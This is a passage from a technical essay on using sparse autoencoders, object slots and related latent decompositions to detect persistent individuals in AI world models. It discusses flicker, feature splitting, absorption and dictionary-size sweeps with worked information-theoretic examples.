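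Dreamer's discrete code looks more like a set of cells. Its variables already have a finite number of values, so they don't need binning. The model also samples the variables separately given the recurrent state, which is the kind of independence that φ_s requires. But the code is only part of the latent state. If a researcher uses the code alone, the recurrent state becomes part of the surroundings, and its memory will show up as leakage. Sampling is also a problem because it can give an unchanged scene different values at successive steps.

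An object slot is a vector reserved for one object. *Dyn-O*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, builds a world model on slots for seven simple video games. Depending on the game, between 31 and 63 slots compete for the 196 patches of each image, and some may stay empty. Two identical fish should get separate slots, which is necessary for detecting individuals.

Using slots as units decides in advance what the measure is supposed to find. The Dyn-O encoder learned to divide images with the help of outlines from a pretrained segmentation model, and its training treats a given slot as the same object at every step. If each slot were autonomous, this would mostly confirm the segmentation. The division is also often wrong. On a score of agreement with the true outlines, where 1 is perfect, Dyn-O averaged 0.51 across four games. A version that always received the segmentation model's outlines scored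 0.74, and one that never did scored 0.33 and often split a single fish among several slots.

### Latents trained to be sparse or separate

Sparsity can also be built into the world model from the start. *LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) trains a joint-embedding model whose latent coordinates are never negative and are often exactly zero. The predictor works on these coordinates directly, so there is no reconstruction error. The model's target distribution isn't the same in every direction, which should also prevent the arbitrary rotation. The coordinates are only moderately sparse, with 28 to 63 per cent active, compared with about 1 per cent in a typical SAE.

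Sparsity didn't harm planning. On a task in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block, LpWM beat a dense model's success rate by up to 57 per cent when both had predictors of intermediate size, and about matched it when both had the largest predictors.

Kuang and colleagues tested what the active coordinates represent in a world where a dot moves through several zones, each with its own force field. A linear probe given only the set of active coordinates identified the zone with 94 to 99 per cent accuracy, and the pattern persisted when the zones looked identical. The dot's position was easier to read from the sizes of the activations, so recording only which coordinates were active would show which law of motion applied but much less about where the dot was.

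In a second world, where a robot arm handles a cube, frame-to-frame changes in the active set had a correlation of 0.87 with the arm's motion and only 0.05 with contact between gripper and cube. Kuang and colleagues then added a loss that rewards keeping the same coordinates active. The correlation with the arm's motion fell to 0.40, while the correlation with the cube's motion rose from under 0.3 to 0.80 and the correlation with contact rose from 0.05 to 0.61. Planning success didn't change, so two models can plan equally well even when the units of one mainly track the arm and those of the other mainly track the cube.

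Zheng and colleagues instead look for the rotation that undoes the blending. Their method, DSReg, relies on different latent variables having different footprints, where a variable's footprint is the set of observed variables it affects. If one latent variable changes only the left of the image and another only the right, any blend of them affects both sides, so the correct rotation is the one with the fewest links between latents and observations. DSReg takes a trained model, fits many local regressions of the observations on the latent vector, and chooses the rotation that makes the regression coefficients sparsest. It needs no labels or decoder, and it loses no information because a rotation is reversible.

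Zheng and colleagues prove that DSReg recovers the true variables, except for their order and signs, under three conditions: the model must already represent the variables correctly up to a rotation, no two variables may have the same footprint, and their effects must not cancel exactly. In tests with learned encoders, DSReg recovered the variables almost perfectly when their footprints differed. When two variables had the same footprint, it recovered only the plane containing both.

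The footprint condition works poorly for moving objects. A footprint includes every observed variable that the latent ever affects. If the observations are pixels and two balls can each roam the whole screen, both balls eventually affect every pixel, so they have the same footprint. Even the horizontal and vertical positions of a single ball have the same footprint. In these cases the theorem guarantees nothing. DSReg might still separate the balls, because its regressions are local and the balls usually affect different pixels at any one moment. All tests of DSReg so far have used simulated or rendered data.

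### Features added afterwards

An SAE works on almost any trained model and leaves it unchanged. It also concentrates information that is spread across the raw coordinates. When Saldyt and Zand used sparse autoencoding on Dreamer's latent state, each Crafter material was represented mostly by one variable. Their evidence is qualitative, and they added the sparsity penalty to the model's own training, which slightly reduced the agent's rewards. Training an SAE on a finished model would avoid that reduction.

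The most direct test on a world model gave less encouraging results. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, the blogger orikabeli trained SAEs on LeWM for the same block-pushing task and tried to move the arm or the block by setting single features. Every attempt failed. Of the five features most useful for predicting the block's vertical position, three responded more strongly to something else, such as its horizontal position. SAEs trained on patch vectors reproduced 97 to 99 per cent of the variance but did no better.

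Simple linear steering did move the arm, so the failure with the arm is probably due to the SAE features. No method moved the block cleanly, which orikabeli blames on the training data, where the block never moves unless the arm does. This is one hobbyist's experiment on one small model, but the explanation should apply widely, since changing the units is unlikely to separate two things that never vary separately in the data.

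| Candidate | Possible values | What it leaves out of the latent state | Separate units for two identical objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | Continuous | Nothing | Not by design |
| Dreamer's discrete code | Finite | The recurrent state | Not by design |
| Object slots | Continuous vectors | Nothing, if the model runs on slots | Yes, when the division is right |
| LpWM latents | Zero or a positive number | Nothing | Not by design |
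| DSReg latents | Continuous | Nothing | Guaranteed only if footprints differ |
| SAE features | Zero or a positive number | The reconstruction error | Only with a place added |

### Kinds and places

A cell's state records what is at a particular place, while a feature's activation usually records how strongly a kind of thing is present. For example, the Crafter variable for wood shows that wood is in view, but not which tree it belongs to.

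Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this distinction precise in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. Their feature code lists the features present anywhere in a scene, and their object code lists the objects present, where each object is a combination of features. The object code determines the feature code, but the feature code doesn't determine the object code, because a scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same feature code as one with a blue square and a red circle. Often only location distinguishes two objects that are otherwise alike.

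Two identical balls may therefore share one feature. If that feature is only on or off, it can't distinguish one ball from two. Its activation might be higher for two balls than for one, but it might also be higher for one large ball. Even a correct count wouldn't track individual balls, because it stays the same when one ball leaves just as another arrives. Suppose half of all runs contain no ball, and the other half contain a new ball at every step that lasts only for that step. The ball feature then stays on or stays off throughout each run, so it has an A* of 1 bit, although no ball has persisted. A researcher also can't use Doubrovinski's test of changing one copy and leaving the other alone, because a single variable represents both.

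If the model keeps a vector for each image patch, pairing each feature with a patch restores information about location. The unit is then "ball feature at patch 12", and two balls activate separate units unless they are in the same patch. This pairing greatly increases the number of variables. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) used 6,144 features and, for one of their models, 256 patches per frame. That makes 1,572,864 units, of which at most 16,384 are active in any frame.

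The attention layers of a transformer pass information between patches, so a patch vector isn't purely local. Patch vectors still seem to keep objects apart well. Huang and colleagues trained probes to recover the object code from pretrained vision transformers. The full set of patch vectors contained almost all the information about which features belonged together, while the summary vector for the whole image contained less than half.

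That result poses a problem for a model with a single latent vector and no patches, because a feature has no patch to be paired with and the vector may lack some of the information. The information Huang and colleagues did find in the summary vector was largely quadratic, meaning that a probe had to multiply pairs of coordinates to read it. An SAE feature is a single direction, so it probably won't capture such information. However, they tested image models, and training a world model to predict two balls puts more pressure on it to represent them separately.

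LpWM and LeWM both reduce the image to one summary vector before predicting. Their encoders produce patch vectors at an earlier stage, and a researcher could train an SAE on those. But the predictor never receives these vectors, so changes in them from step to step would reflect the sequence of images rather than the dynamics the model has learned.

Adding place also brings back the glider's problem, since no single unit follows a ball from patch to patch. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, solve this by reading each feature at whichever patch contains the ball's centre. They could do this because they had generated the videos and knew where the ball was. Someone looking for unknown individuals would first need a tracker, and building one requires already deciding what counts as the same thing.

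Li and colleagues used this method to ask whether video models have features for motion itself. A sequence of features for "ball here" and "ball slightly further left" can look like a feature for leftward motion. To rule this out, they spread the starting positions so widely that the ball was equally likely to be anywhere on the screen in every frame. A feature that depends only on position then has the same expected activation throughout, so its expected covariance with speed is zero. Any reliable covariance must come from something that can only be defined using more than one frame.

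Using 3,000 videos of a white ball, Li and colleagues found such features in all three video models they tested, but none in DINOv2, which processes each frame alone. These features matter for leakage because a ball's next position depends on its velocity as well as its present position. If the chosen units record only position, velocity counts as part of the surroundings, and even a perfectly tracked ball will appear to leak.

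### How features behave in video

Dokme and Vishwanath provide the most thorough evidence on how SAE features change over time. They took patch vectors from the pretrained models DINOv2 and VideoMAE, the latter of which processes whole clips. Neither model predicts the effects of actions, so they aren't world models of the kind discussed here. The clips came from Something-Something v2, which shows hands handling objects, and Kinetics-400, which covers 400 kinds of action. They trained each SAE on 10,000 clips with three random seeds, using a TopK encoder that kept 64 features active in each patch.

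Lag-1 autocorrelation measures a feature's stability as the correlation between its value in one frame and its value in the next. For DINOv2 on Something-Something, the raw coordinates averaged 0.435. The SAE features averaged 0.277, 36 per cent lower, and 95 per cent of them were below 0.3. For example, a feature for a hand pushing an object might be on in frame 3, off in frame 4 and on again in frame 6.

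Dokme and Vishwanath attribute the loss to TopK selection. The encoder treats each patch in each frame separately, and a slight change in the image can alter which features are selected. In the earlier example of a dictionary with four directions and k = 2, the products 3, 2, 1 and −3 left the first two features on. If the next frame gives 3, 1.4, 1.6 and −3, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's activation drops from 2 to 0, although the latent vector still contains 1.4 of it.

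This explanation is plausible, but the experiments can't show whether TopK selection is the main cause, because the alternatives performed too poorly for a useful comparison. Dokme and Vishwanath tried two softer selection rules, but these kept far fewer features active. Even the best reported setting for these rules reconstructed the vectors worse than always predicting their average, with an R² of −0.32 compared with 0.309 for a matched TopK version.

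Their remedy is a contrastive loss. It rewards the SAE when the code f for patch p in one frame resembles the code for the same patch in the next frame more than it resembles the codes of other patches:

L_temp = −log [ exp(sim(f_{t,p}, f_{t+1,p})/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(f_{t,p}, f_{t+1,j})/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two codes, j runs over the patches in the training batch, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between those patches. Some versions also use Matryoshka grouping, which requires the first fifth of the dictionary to reconstruct the vector without the rest.

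| DINOv2 on Something-Something | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Reconstruction (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 0.435 | – |
| Standard SAE | 0.277 | 0.454 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.299 | 0.320 |
| Contrastive loss and grouping, balanced settings | 0.360 | 0.334 |
| Contrastive loss and grouping, tuned for stability | 0.462 | 0.281 |

The contrastive loss alone recovers little of what was lost. Only the combination with grouping, tuned for stability, exceeds the raw coordinates. However, it leaves 72 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 55 per cent for the standard SAE. This is a serious drawback for detecting individuals, because the omitted part may return as leakage. A linear probe on the tuned version's features still identified 20.0 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 19.1 per cent for the standard SAE and 17.4 per cent for the raw coordinates.

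The benefits also depend on the model and the data. The contrastive loss barely changed how well a probe recognized actions from VideoMAE. On Kinetics-400, the standard SAE reduced accuracy with DINOv2 from 33.3 to 28.3 per cent, and contrastive training raised it only to 30.5. Dokme and Vishwanath think camera movement is probably why, since their loss assumes that a patch shows roughly the same thing from one frame to the next.

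That assumption is a bigger problem for individuals than for action recognition. The loss pairs fixed positions over time instead of tracking objects. When a ball rolls from patch 12 to patch 13, the ball feature at patch 12 should switch off, but the loss rewards it for staying on. Features of a stationary background satisfy the loss more easily. Autocorrelation at a fixed patch has the same bias, because a perfect ball feature would score badly if the ball moved quickly. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the features follow objects.

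### What flicker costs

The frozen bit from the toy world, whose A* is 1 bit, shows how much flicker can distort the measures. Suppose its feature never fires when the bit is 0 and, when the bit is 1, fires only 70 per cent of the times it should, independently at each step. Two consecutive values of the feature then have these probabilities:

| | Next step on | Next step off |
|---|---|---|
| On now | 0.245 | 0.105 |
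| Off now | 0.105 | 0.545 |

The feature is on 35 per cent of the time, so its entropy is h(0.35) = 0.934 bits, and the entropy of the pair is 1.657 bits. Its autonomy is

A* = 0.934 + 0.934 − 1.657 ≈ 0.21 bits

Autonomy has fallen by almost four fifths, although the world has not changed. If the rest of the latent state still contains the bit, the feature also leaks. Knowing the bit as well as the feature's present value improves prediction of the feature by about 0.28 bits, which is the nC. A perfect individual now leaks more than it retains. The check on the feature's own history finds about 0.15 of those 0.28 bits.

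This feature still has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.54, well above the average of 0.277 for the standard video SAE. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because real scenes change and real activations are graded, but the 70 per cent in the example isn't an extreme assumption.

Flicker leaves a recognizable pattern in how often an active feature is active again a given number of steps later. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) applied SAEs to seven robot-control models and measured this return rate, among other things. The paper averages it over several delays, but looking at each delay separately is more informative. For the flickering feature, the return rate is 70 per cent at every delay, twice the feature's overall rate of 35 per cent. If a feature instead has a 30 per cent chance of switching off for good at each step, the return rate falls from 70 to 49 to 34 per cent.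 A return rate that stays flat above the overall rate suggests a persistent thing with an unreliable feature, while a falling one suggests that the thing itself is going away.

Persistence within a run isn't enough. Mai and colleagues also used a classifier to identify features specific to particular episodes, objects or fragments of movement. In one model, Cosmos Policy, these made up at least 80 per cent of the working features. Such a feature may stay on for a long time, but it is of little use in a measure that compares many runs.

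### Reducing flicker

Smoothing the activations is the simplest remedy, but it can create persistence where there is none. The noise bit b in the toy world has an A* of 0. If a researcher records it as on whenever it was 1 at either of the last two steps, successive records overlap, and A* rises to 0.13 bits. Dokme and Vishwanath write that smoothing improves stability by construction, but in their tests on video, only one of three smoothed versions was more stable than the standard SAE, scoring 0.280 against 0.277. The other two scored 0.210 and 0.150, and all three versions cut action-recognition accuracy by more than half.

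Temporal SAEs change the training instead. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which Dokme and Vishwanath extended from language models to video, divides the dictionary into high-level and low-level features. A contrastive loss, applied only to the high-level features, encourages them to have similar activations on neighbouring words, while the low-level features can vary freely. This division makes sense for individuals too, since a ball's identity should persist while its position changes.

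Contrastive training is also safer than smoothing. The trained encoder still processes one frame at a time, so it can't carry a feature over from the previous frame and can only favour directions that are already stable in the latent state. But the dictionary is no longer neutral, because its training rewarded something close to what A* measures. A fair comparison would include a second dictionary trained the same way on shuffled frames, with both tested on new recordings.

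A researcher may be able to reduce the flicker without changing the dictionary. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in language models, the signal along a feature's direction continues in the hidden state after the feature switches off, even for ordinary SAEs not trained for stability. If world models behave similarly, much of the flicker is in the encoder and not in the latent state. A researcher could use the dictionary to choose a direction and then record how far the latent vector extends along it, without TopK selection. In the toy example, this would restore the full 1 bit, provided the latent state holds the bit steadily.

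The drawback is that directions in a large dictionary overlap, so the amount along the ball direction may also rise when something that only resembles a ball appears. The sparse encoder is partly meant to filter out such interference. Still, this is the easiest remedy to try first, because it needs no retraining and anyone can compare the two readings on the same recording.

Recurrent models let us follow a unit more directly, because their memory is explicit. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) studies language models that store their memory in a matrix. In the main one, Gated DeltaNet, each word adds the product of two vectors to the matrix, and forget gates gradually shrink its existing contents. Young trained an SAE whose dictionary entries have the same form as these additions, so an entry can replace an addition. At 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions, replacing an addition with the matching entry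 disturbed the model's output less than deleting the addition did.

A formula predicts how a small change to the memory affects later output. It multiplies the forget gates between the change and the later step, then accounts for how strongly that step reads the changed part of the memory. Its predictions had a median R² of 0.98. Researchers can use such a formula to calculate how long a change to the memory persists, instead of inferring it from a feature that activates intermittently.

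In one larger model, replacement with Young's method did no better than chance, and fewer than 1 per cent of the dictionary entries reappeared when Young retrained from another random start. The method also does not fit Dreamer directly, because Dreamer's recurrent state is a vector and its gates act on each coordinate separately. The nearest equivalent would be to train a dictionary on the changes from h_t to h_{t+1} and use the recorded gates to estimate how long each change lasts.

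## Choosing the dictionary size

The researcher picks the number of SAE features before training, whereas the number of cells in a cellular automaton is set by its designer. When the features are used as units, this choice also sets how finely the units divide the world. A small dictionary might have one feature for a ball. A larger one might have separate features for a ball on the left and a ball on the right, and a still larger one might have a feature for every combination of position and colour. If a measure detects one individual with the smallest dictionary and four with the largest, the researcher needs to know how much of the difference comes from the dictionary.

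The main experiments on dictionary size used language models, text-embedding models (which turn a text into a single vector) and artificial data. Applying their results to world models is therefore an inference.

### New features and reworked ones

Leask and colleagues trained their eight GPT-2 dictionaries on the same layer, doubling the size each time. The average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44, while the squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. To find out what the extra features did, they developed stitching, a method of moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checking whether the reconstruction improves.

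For each feature in the larger dictionary, Leask and colleagues found the most similar direction in the smaller one, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Adding a feature whose best match was below 0.7 usually reduced the error, so the feature represented something that the smaller dictionary lacked. When the best match was above 0.7, adding the feature usually increased the error, because the stitched dictionary then represented the same thing twice. Such a feature has to replace its counterparts, so they linked every pair of features above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a whole. They moved in stages from 768 features to 12,288 by adding new features and then swapping groups, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

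Of the 1,536 features in the second dictionary, 657 were new by this standard. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3. The rest mostly represented information that the smaller dictionary already captured, but with fewer features active at once. When the two dictionaries were the same size, 94 per cent of features had a match, so size seems to account for most of the difference.

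Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete. To test whether the features of large dictionaries are atomic, meaning that they can't be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four of its 2,304 meta-features. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, German things and a few others.

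The breakdown explains only 55 per cent of the variance of the directions, but it isn't arbitrary. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The meta-features also resembled the features of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2. Apparently, many features of a large dictionary combine things that a small one represents separately.

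### Why sparsity divides and combines features

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each pair, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The nine features contain no more information than the six, but they incur a lower sparsity penalty. Suppose blue and square are perpendicular directions of length 1. The six-feature code for a blue square has two activations of 1, totalling 2. A single direction of length 1 halfway between them gives the same perfect reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Researchers call this merging of independent attributes "composition".

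The same saving causes absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes in language models. Every occurrence of the word "short" is also a word starting with S, so an SAE with a feature for each would have to activate both. To activate only one, it can mix the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and leave the general feature silent. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S fired on most of them but not on "short". A feature for "short" fired instead and supplied the first-letter information. When Chanin and colleagues removed the first-letter part of this feature's direction, the feature stopped affecting how the model spelled the word.

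Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, and it became more common as dictionaries grew wider or sparser. In feature splitting, a general feature can disappear. For example, separate features for commas, full stops and question marks might replace a single feature for punctuation marks.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows that better training wouldn't solve this. Dorrell assumes an ideal encoder and a penalty on the sum of the activations, and derives a condition that the features of any optimal dictionary must meet. If the directions of two features are at an angle θ, and the second feature's activation is rescaled so that its average is 0 and its value when off is −1, then −cos θ must lie within the range of values that the rescaled activation takes while the first feature is off.

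If the first feature is "dog" and the second is "labrador", then "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. This forces cos θ to be 1, so the two features must have the same direction. A dictionary with a complete dog feature and a distinct labrador feature is therefore never optimal. Splitting avoids the problem by replacing "dog" with separate breeds, and absorption avoids it by turning "dog" into "dog other than a labrador". In both cases, the resulting features are never on together, which the condition allows.

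Dorrell checked about 3,700 features of a GPT-2 dictionary. No pair broke the condition on the kind of text used for training, but some did on French, German and computer code. A dictionary trained on one kind of simulation may also fit another kind badly, so the measure should use new recordings of the same kind of simulation. Dorrell also shows that an optimal dictionary with no size limit can give every data point its own direction, in which case its features couldn't follow anything through time.

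The theory doesn't cover TopK, which limits the number of active features but doesn't penalize each one. The earlier proof by Chanin and colleagues is even narrower. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the proof compares dictionaries within one simple family and doesn't show that the best dictionary overall has absorption.

Continuous quantities can cause splitting even without a hierarchy. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider features that occupy several dimensions, such as the months of the year, which form a ring in the language model Mistral-7B. If a feature has d dimensions and length t, and only k < d directions may be active at once, then the number of directions needed to keep the error below ε is at least

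C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

for some constant C. On a circle with one active direction, halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number. With activations that can't be negative, an error of at most 10 per cent of the radius takes 32 directions, and 5 per cent takes 63. If two directions may be active together, four are enough for perfect reconstruction: up, down, left and right. The position of a ball on a screen is just this kind of quantity, so a strict sparsity limit may produce dozens of "ball here" features.

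Dalili and Mahdavi propose making the unit a group of directions that switches on or off as a whole. In Mistral-7B, one such group contained the entire ring of months. On GPT-2, the groups reduced absorption but reconstructed the vectors less accurately. In a measure of individuality, each group would be a unit whose state is several numbers, somewhat like an object slot. The researcher would then also have to choose the number and size of the groups.

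### General features can return

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, present the strongest evidence that dictionary size matters less than this suggests. They assume that a model's vectors are sparse sums of a fixed set of atomic directions. They prove that, if the limit on active features equals the true number, larger dictionaries recover more of these directions, starting with the most common. A version of the theorem for hierarchies predicts that a large enough dictionary will have both general and specific features.

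They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in every one of the five larger sizes. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 60 per cent for one model and 66 per cent for the other.

General features sometimes disappeared and then came back as the dictionary grew. In the smallest dictionary for one model, a feature for words starting with A fired on 96 per cent of words starting with "ab". At 2,048 features, the closest equivalent fired on only 24 per cent of them, because a narrower feature fired instead. At 131,072 features, a general feature fired on 95 per cent, alongside separate features for prefixes such as "ab" and "ap". But Peng and colleagues had allowed 128 active features in the largest dictionaries and only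 32 in the smallest. When they raised the limit for the smaller dictionaries to match, the dip disappeared. This suggests that excessive sparsity caused the splitting, at least in this case.

These results seem to contradict Dorrell's because the two theories penalize activations differently. Dorrell's theory penalizes every additional activation, however large the dictionary. Under the fixed limit of Peng and colleagues, a second active feature adds no penalty until the code reaches the limit. A researcher working with a world model should therefore vary the limit as well as the dictionary size. The true number of active features is unknown, though, and a world model's latent states may not be sums of atoms. Even in the embedding models, about three in ten directions failed to persist, which is enough to change a count of individuals.

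### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE tries to keep general and specific features in one dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and require the first m of them to reconstruct the vector without the rest, for several values of m at once:

L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α L_aux

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features. For Gemma 2 2B, m ranged from 2,048 to 65,536. If an early feature for words starting with S stopped firing on "short", a later "short" feature could compensate in the full reconstruction but not in the smaller ones that exclude it. Training therefore favors keeping the early feature active on "short".

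With an average of 40 active features, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on a first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a standard dictionary. It needed one feature per letter, while the standard dictionary spread the information over three. But it explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

There is also evidence for nesting from artificial data, where the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built vectors from 16,384 features, many of them arranged in hierarchies. Of the five designs they compared, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, although they reconstructed the vectors poorly. No design recovered the features perfectly.

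The main drawback is hedging, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) identified in dictionaries with too few features. If two things tend to occur together and only one of them gets a feature, the SAE can lower its error by mixing some of the other into that feature. In a test with one general feature, one specific feature and room for only one direction, the learned direction contained about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one. Hedging was far worse in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but some remained even at 65,536. The innermost part of a nested dictionary is itself a small dictionary, so nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging. Giving the inner parts less weight in the loss helped on several tests but solved neither problem.

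Hedging may be worse than absorption for detecting individuals. If a ball feature contains some of the paddle, the ball and paddle will appear coupled even when they move independently, and no grouping of features will remove the mixture. An absorbed feature has gaps, but other features in the dictionary fill them.

According to *Tree SAE* (2026), earlier hierarchical designs, including Matryoshka, also don't indicate which specific feature belongs to which general one. A researcher who wants to treat a ball feature and its narrower versions as one unit therefore still has to link them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states that training isn't guaranteed to produce the same useful features at different sparsity levels or in different runs.

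### What splitting does to a measure

The frozen bit c from the toy world, which has an A* of 1 bit and no leakage, shows what is at stake. Suppose a larger dictionary splits its feature in two. At every step, a fresh fair coin decides which of the two features represents the bit:

f₁ = 1 if c = 1 and the coin lands heads

f₂ = 1 if c = 1 and the coin lands tails

Each feature is on a quarter of the time, so its entropy is h(0.25) = 0.811 bits. It is on at two successive steps with probability 1/8, on and then off with probability 1/8, off and then on with probability 1/8, and off at both with probability 5/8. The entropy of these four outcomes is 1.549 bits, which gives

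A* = 0.811 + 0.811 − 1.549 ≈ 0.07 bits

Given only f₁, the uncertainty about its next value is 1.549 − 0.811 = 0.738 bits. Given f₂ as well, c is known, and the only remaining uncertainty is the coin in the half of runs where c is 1, which averages 0.5 bits. The nC is the difference, about 0.24 bits. The perfectly persistent thing has been split into two features, each of which leaks more than three times as much information as it retains.

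Together, f₁ and f₂ reveal c, so the pair has an A* of 1 bit and no leakage. Because the two features never fire at the same time, they also have 0.811 + 0.811 − 1.5 ≈ 0.12 bits of mutual information within a single step, all of it created by the dictionary. The whole-minus-parts version of Φ is 1 − 0.07 − 0.07, or about 0.85 bits, which correctly indicates that the two features belong together but also wrongly implies strong integration inside something that has no parts.

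With only two fragments, the search procedure of Krakauer and colleagues works. Adding f₂ to f₁ raises autonomy and lowers leakage, so the second feature belongs. It runs into trouble when the dictionary splits c into four features and a fresh four-sided die picks one at each step:

| Fragments in the set | A* | nC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 |

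Adding the second and third fragments raises leakage, and only adding the fourth brings it to zero. A search that adds one feature at a time, and only if it lowers leakage, would stop after the first fragment. The researcher therefore has to group the fragments before applying the measure.

Absorption has a similar effect. If a "ball at wall" feature fires instead of the general ball feature whenever the ball touches a wall, and this happens at 30 per cent of steps, independently each time, the general feature behaves exactly like the flickering feature considered earlier, with an A* of 0.21 bits and an nC of 0.28. Here, however, the "ball at wall" feature fires during the gaps, so the two features together regain the full bit.

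The effect of splitting an individual into fragments depends on how fast it switches between them. If the fresh coin is replaced by the side of the screen that the ball is on, and the ball changes sides once in 20 steps on average, each fragment has an A* of about 0.65 bits and an nC of only 0.02. Fast switching hides the individual, but slow switching makes it look like two, a left ball and a right ball, each persistent and nearly closed. This may be the more serious error when counting individuals, because neither feature looks wrong on its own. The two features are never active together, which is a useful warning sign, since two real balls could be on the screen at once. It isn't proof, because some real things exclude each other too.

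### What composition does to a measure

Composition can make two unrelated things look like one. Biehl's measure keeps the frozen bits a and c apart when each is a unit of its own. Now suppose the dictionary has a single feature g that is on only when a and c are both 1. The pattern "g is on now and on at the next step" has probability 1/4, and so does each of its halves. Its integration is

log₂ [ 0.25 / (0.25 × 0.25) ] = 2 bits

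The measure can't split g into a and c because it treats g as indivisible. The autonomy scores don't reveal the problem either, since g's A* of 0.81 bits and nC of 0 would make it an excellent individual.

If one attribute persists and the other changes at random, composition gives the same numbers as splitting. Suppose the fresh coin in the earlier example is a flashing light elsewhere in the scene. Then f₁ is the composed feature "c is 1 and the light is on", and its A* is still 0.07 bits, so the unrelated light hides a persistent thing.

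Composition is sometimes what the researcher needs, because a "red square" feature records which colour belongs to which shape. But the sparsity penalty also encourages composition when the attributes belong to different objects, and the resulting feature is then misleading.

### Running several sizes

The obvious safeguard is to repeat the analysis at several sizes and keep only the individuals that survive. No published procedure does this for individuality, but the methods of Leask and colleagues and of Peng and colleagues supply most of the parts:

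1. Choose a range of sizes in advance, for example doubling from 512 to 32,768, and train a dictionary at each size with at least two limits on the number of active features.
2. Match features between sizes, using both their directions and their activations on the same recordings.
3. At each size, group the features that appear to be fragments of one feature in a smaller dictionary.
4. Compute the measure for the groups on new recordings, including the groups' combined autonomy and leakage.
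5. Keep an individual only if a matching one appears at every size in the range.

In the splitting example, a group can count as on whenever any of its members is on. Combining f₁ and f₂ this way recovers c, with an A* of 1 bit and no leakage. If the fragments also encode where something is, it's better to record which member is on.

Grouping is the hardest step, and similarity of direction isn't a reliable guide. In the colour and shape example, a "blue square" direction halfway between blue and square has a similarity of 0.707 to each of them, just above the threshold of 0.7. Each of the nine features is then linked to a colour and a shape, and these links join all fifteen features of the two dictionaries into one group. The same threshold can also be too high for real fragments. In one of the 2,048-feature dictionaries of Peng and colleagues, the "ab" feature contained 0.85 of the specific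 direction and only 0.36 of the general "a" direction, so the threshold would probably miss the relation. Leask and colleagues had to lower the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 when they moved from GPT-2 to Gemma.

Activations give a more direct test. A fragment should fire almost only when the general feature in the smaller dictionary fires, and the fragments together should cover most of the general feature's activity. Peng and colleagues used correlations between activations to find 114,762 pairs of general and specific features within a single dictionary, so a search on this scale is practical. For composed features, the researcher should let groups overlap, so that "blue square" belongs to both a group for blue and a group for squares, and then test whether each group persists without the other.

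The grouping rule shouldn't use autonomy or leakage. If a researcher keeps merging features until leakage disappears, a closed group at the end shows only that the search worked. The rule also shouldn't rely only on features firing close together in time, because two things that often appear together would end up in one group.

Surviving the sweep is good evidence that an individual doesn't depend on one dictionary size. But the sweep can't remove faults that all the dictionaries share, such as merging two objects that never move separately in the recordings. It will also reject some real individuals, especially rare ones that get a feature only in the largest dictionaries. A researcher could record these separately, with the size at which each first appears. Retraining a dictionary at the same size may also change a feature, so each size needs more than one training run.

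### Choosing a size to suit the task

If no dictionary size gives the one correct set of units, Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and using whichever works best for the task. This is sensible for many purposes. For example, someone who wants to detect the sentiment of a review can compare the dictionaries by their accuracy on labelled reviews. But in Leask and colleagues' tests, the best size varied from one dataset to another.

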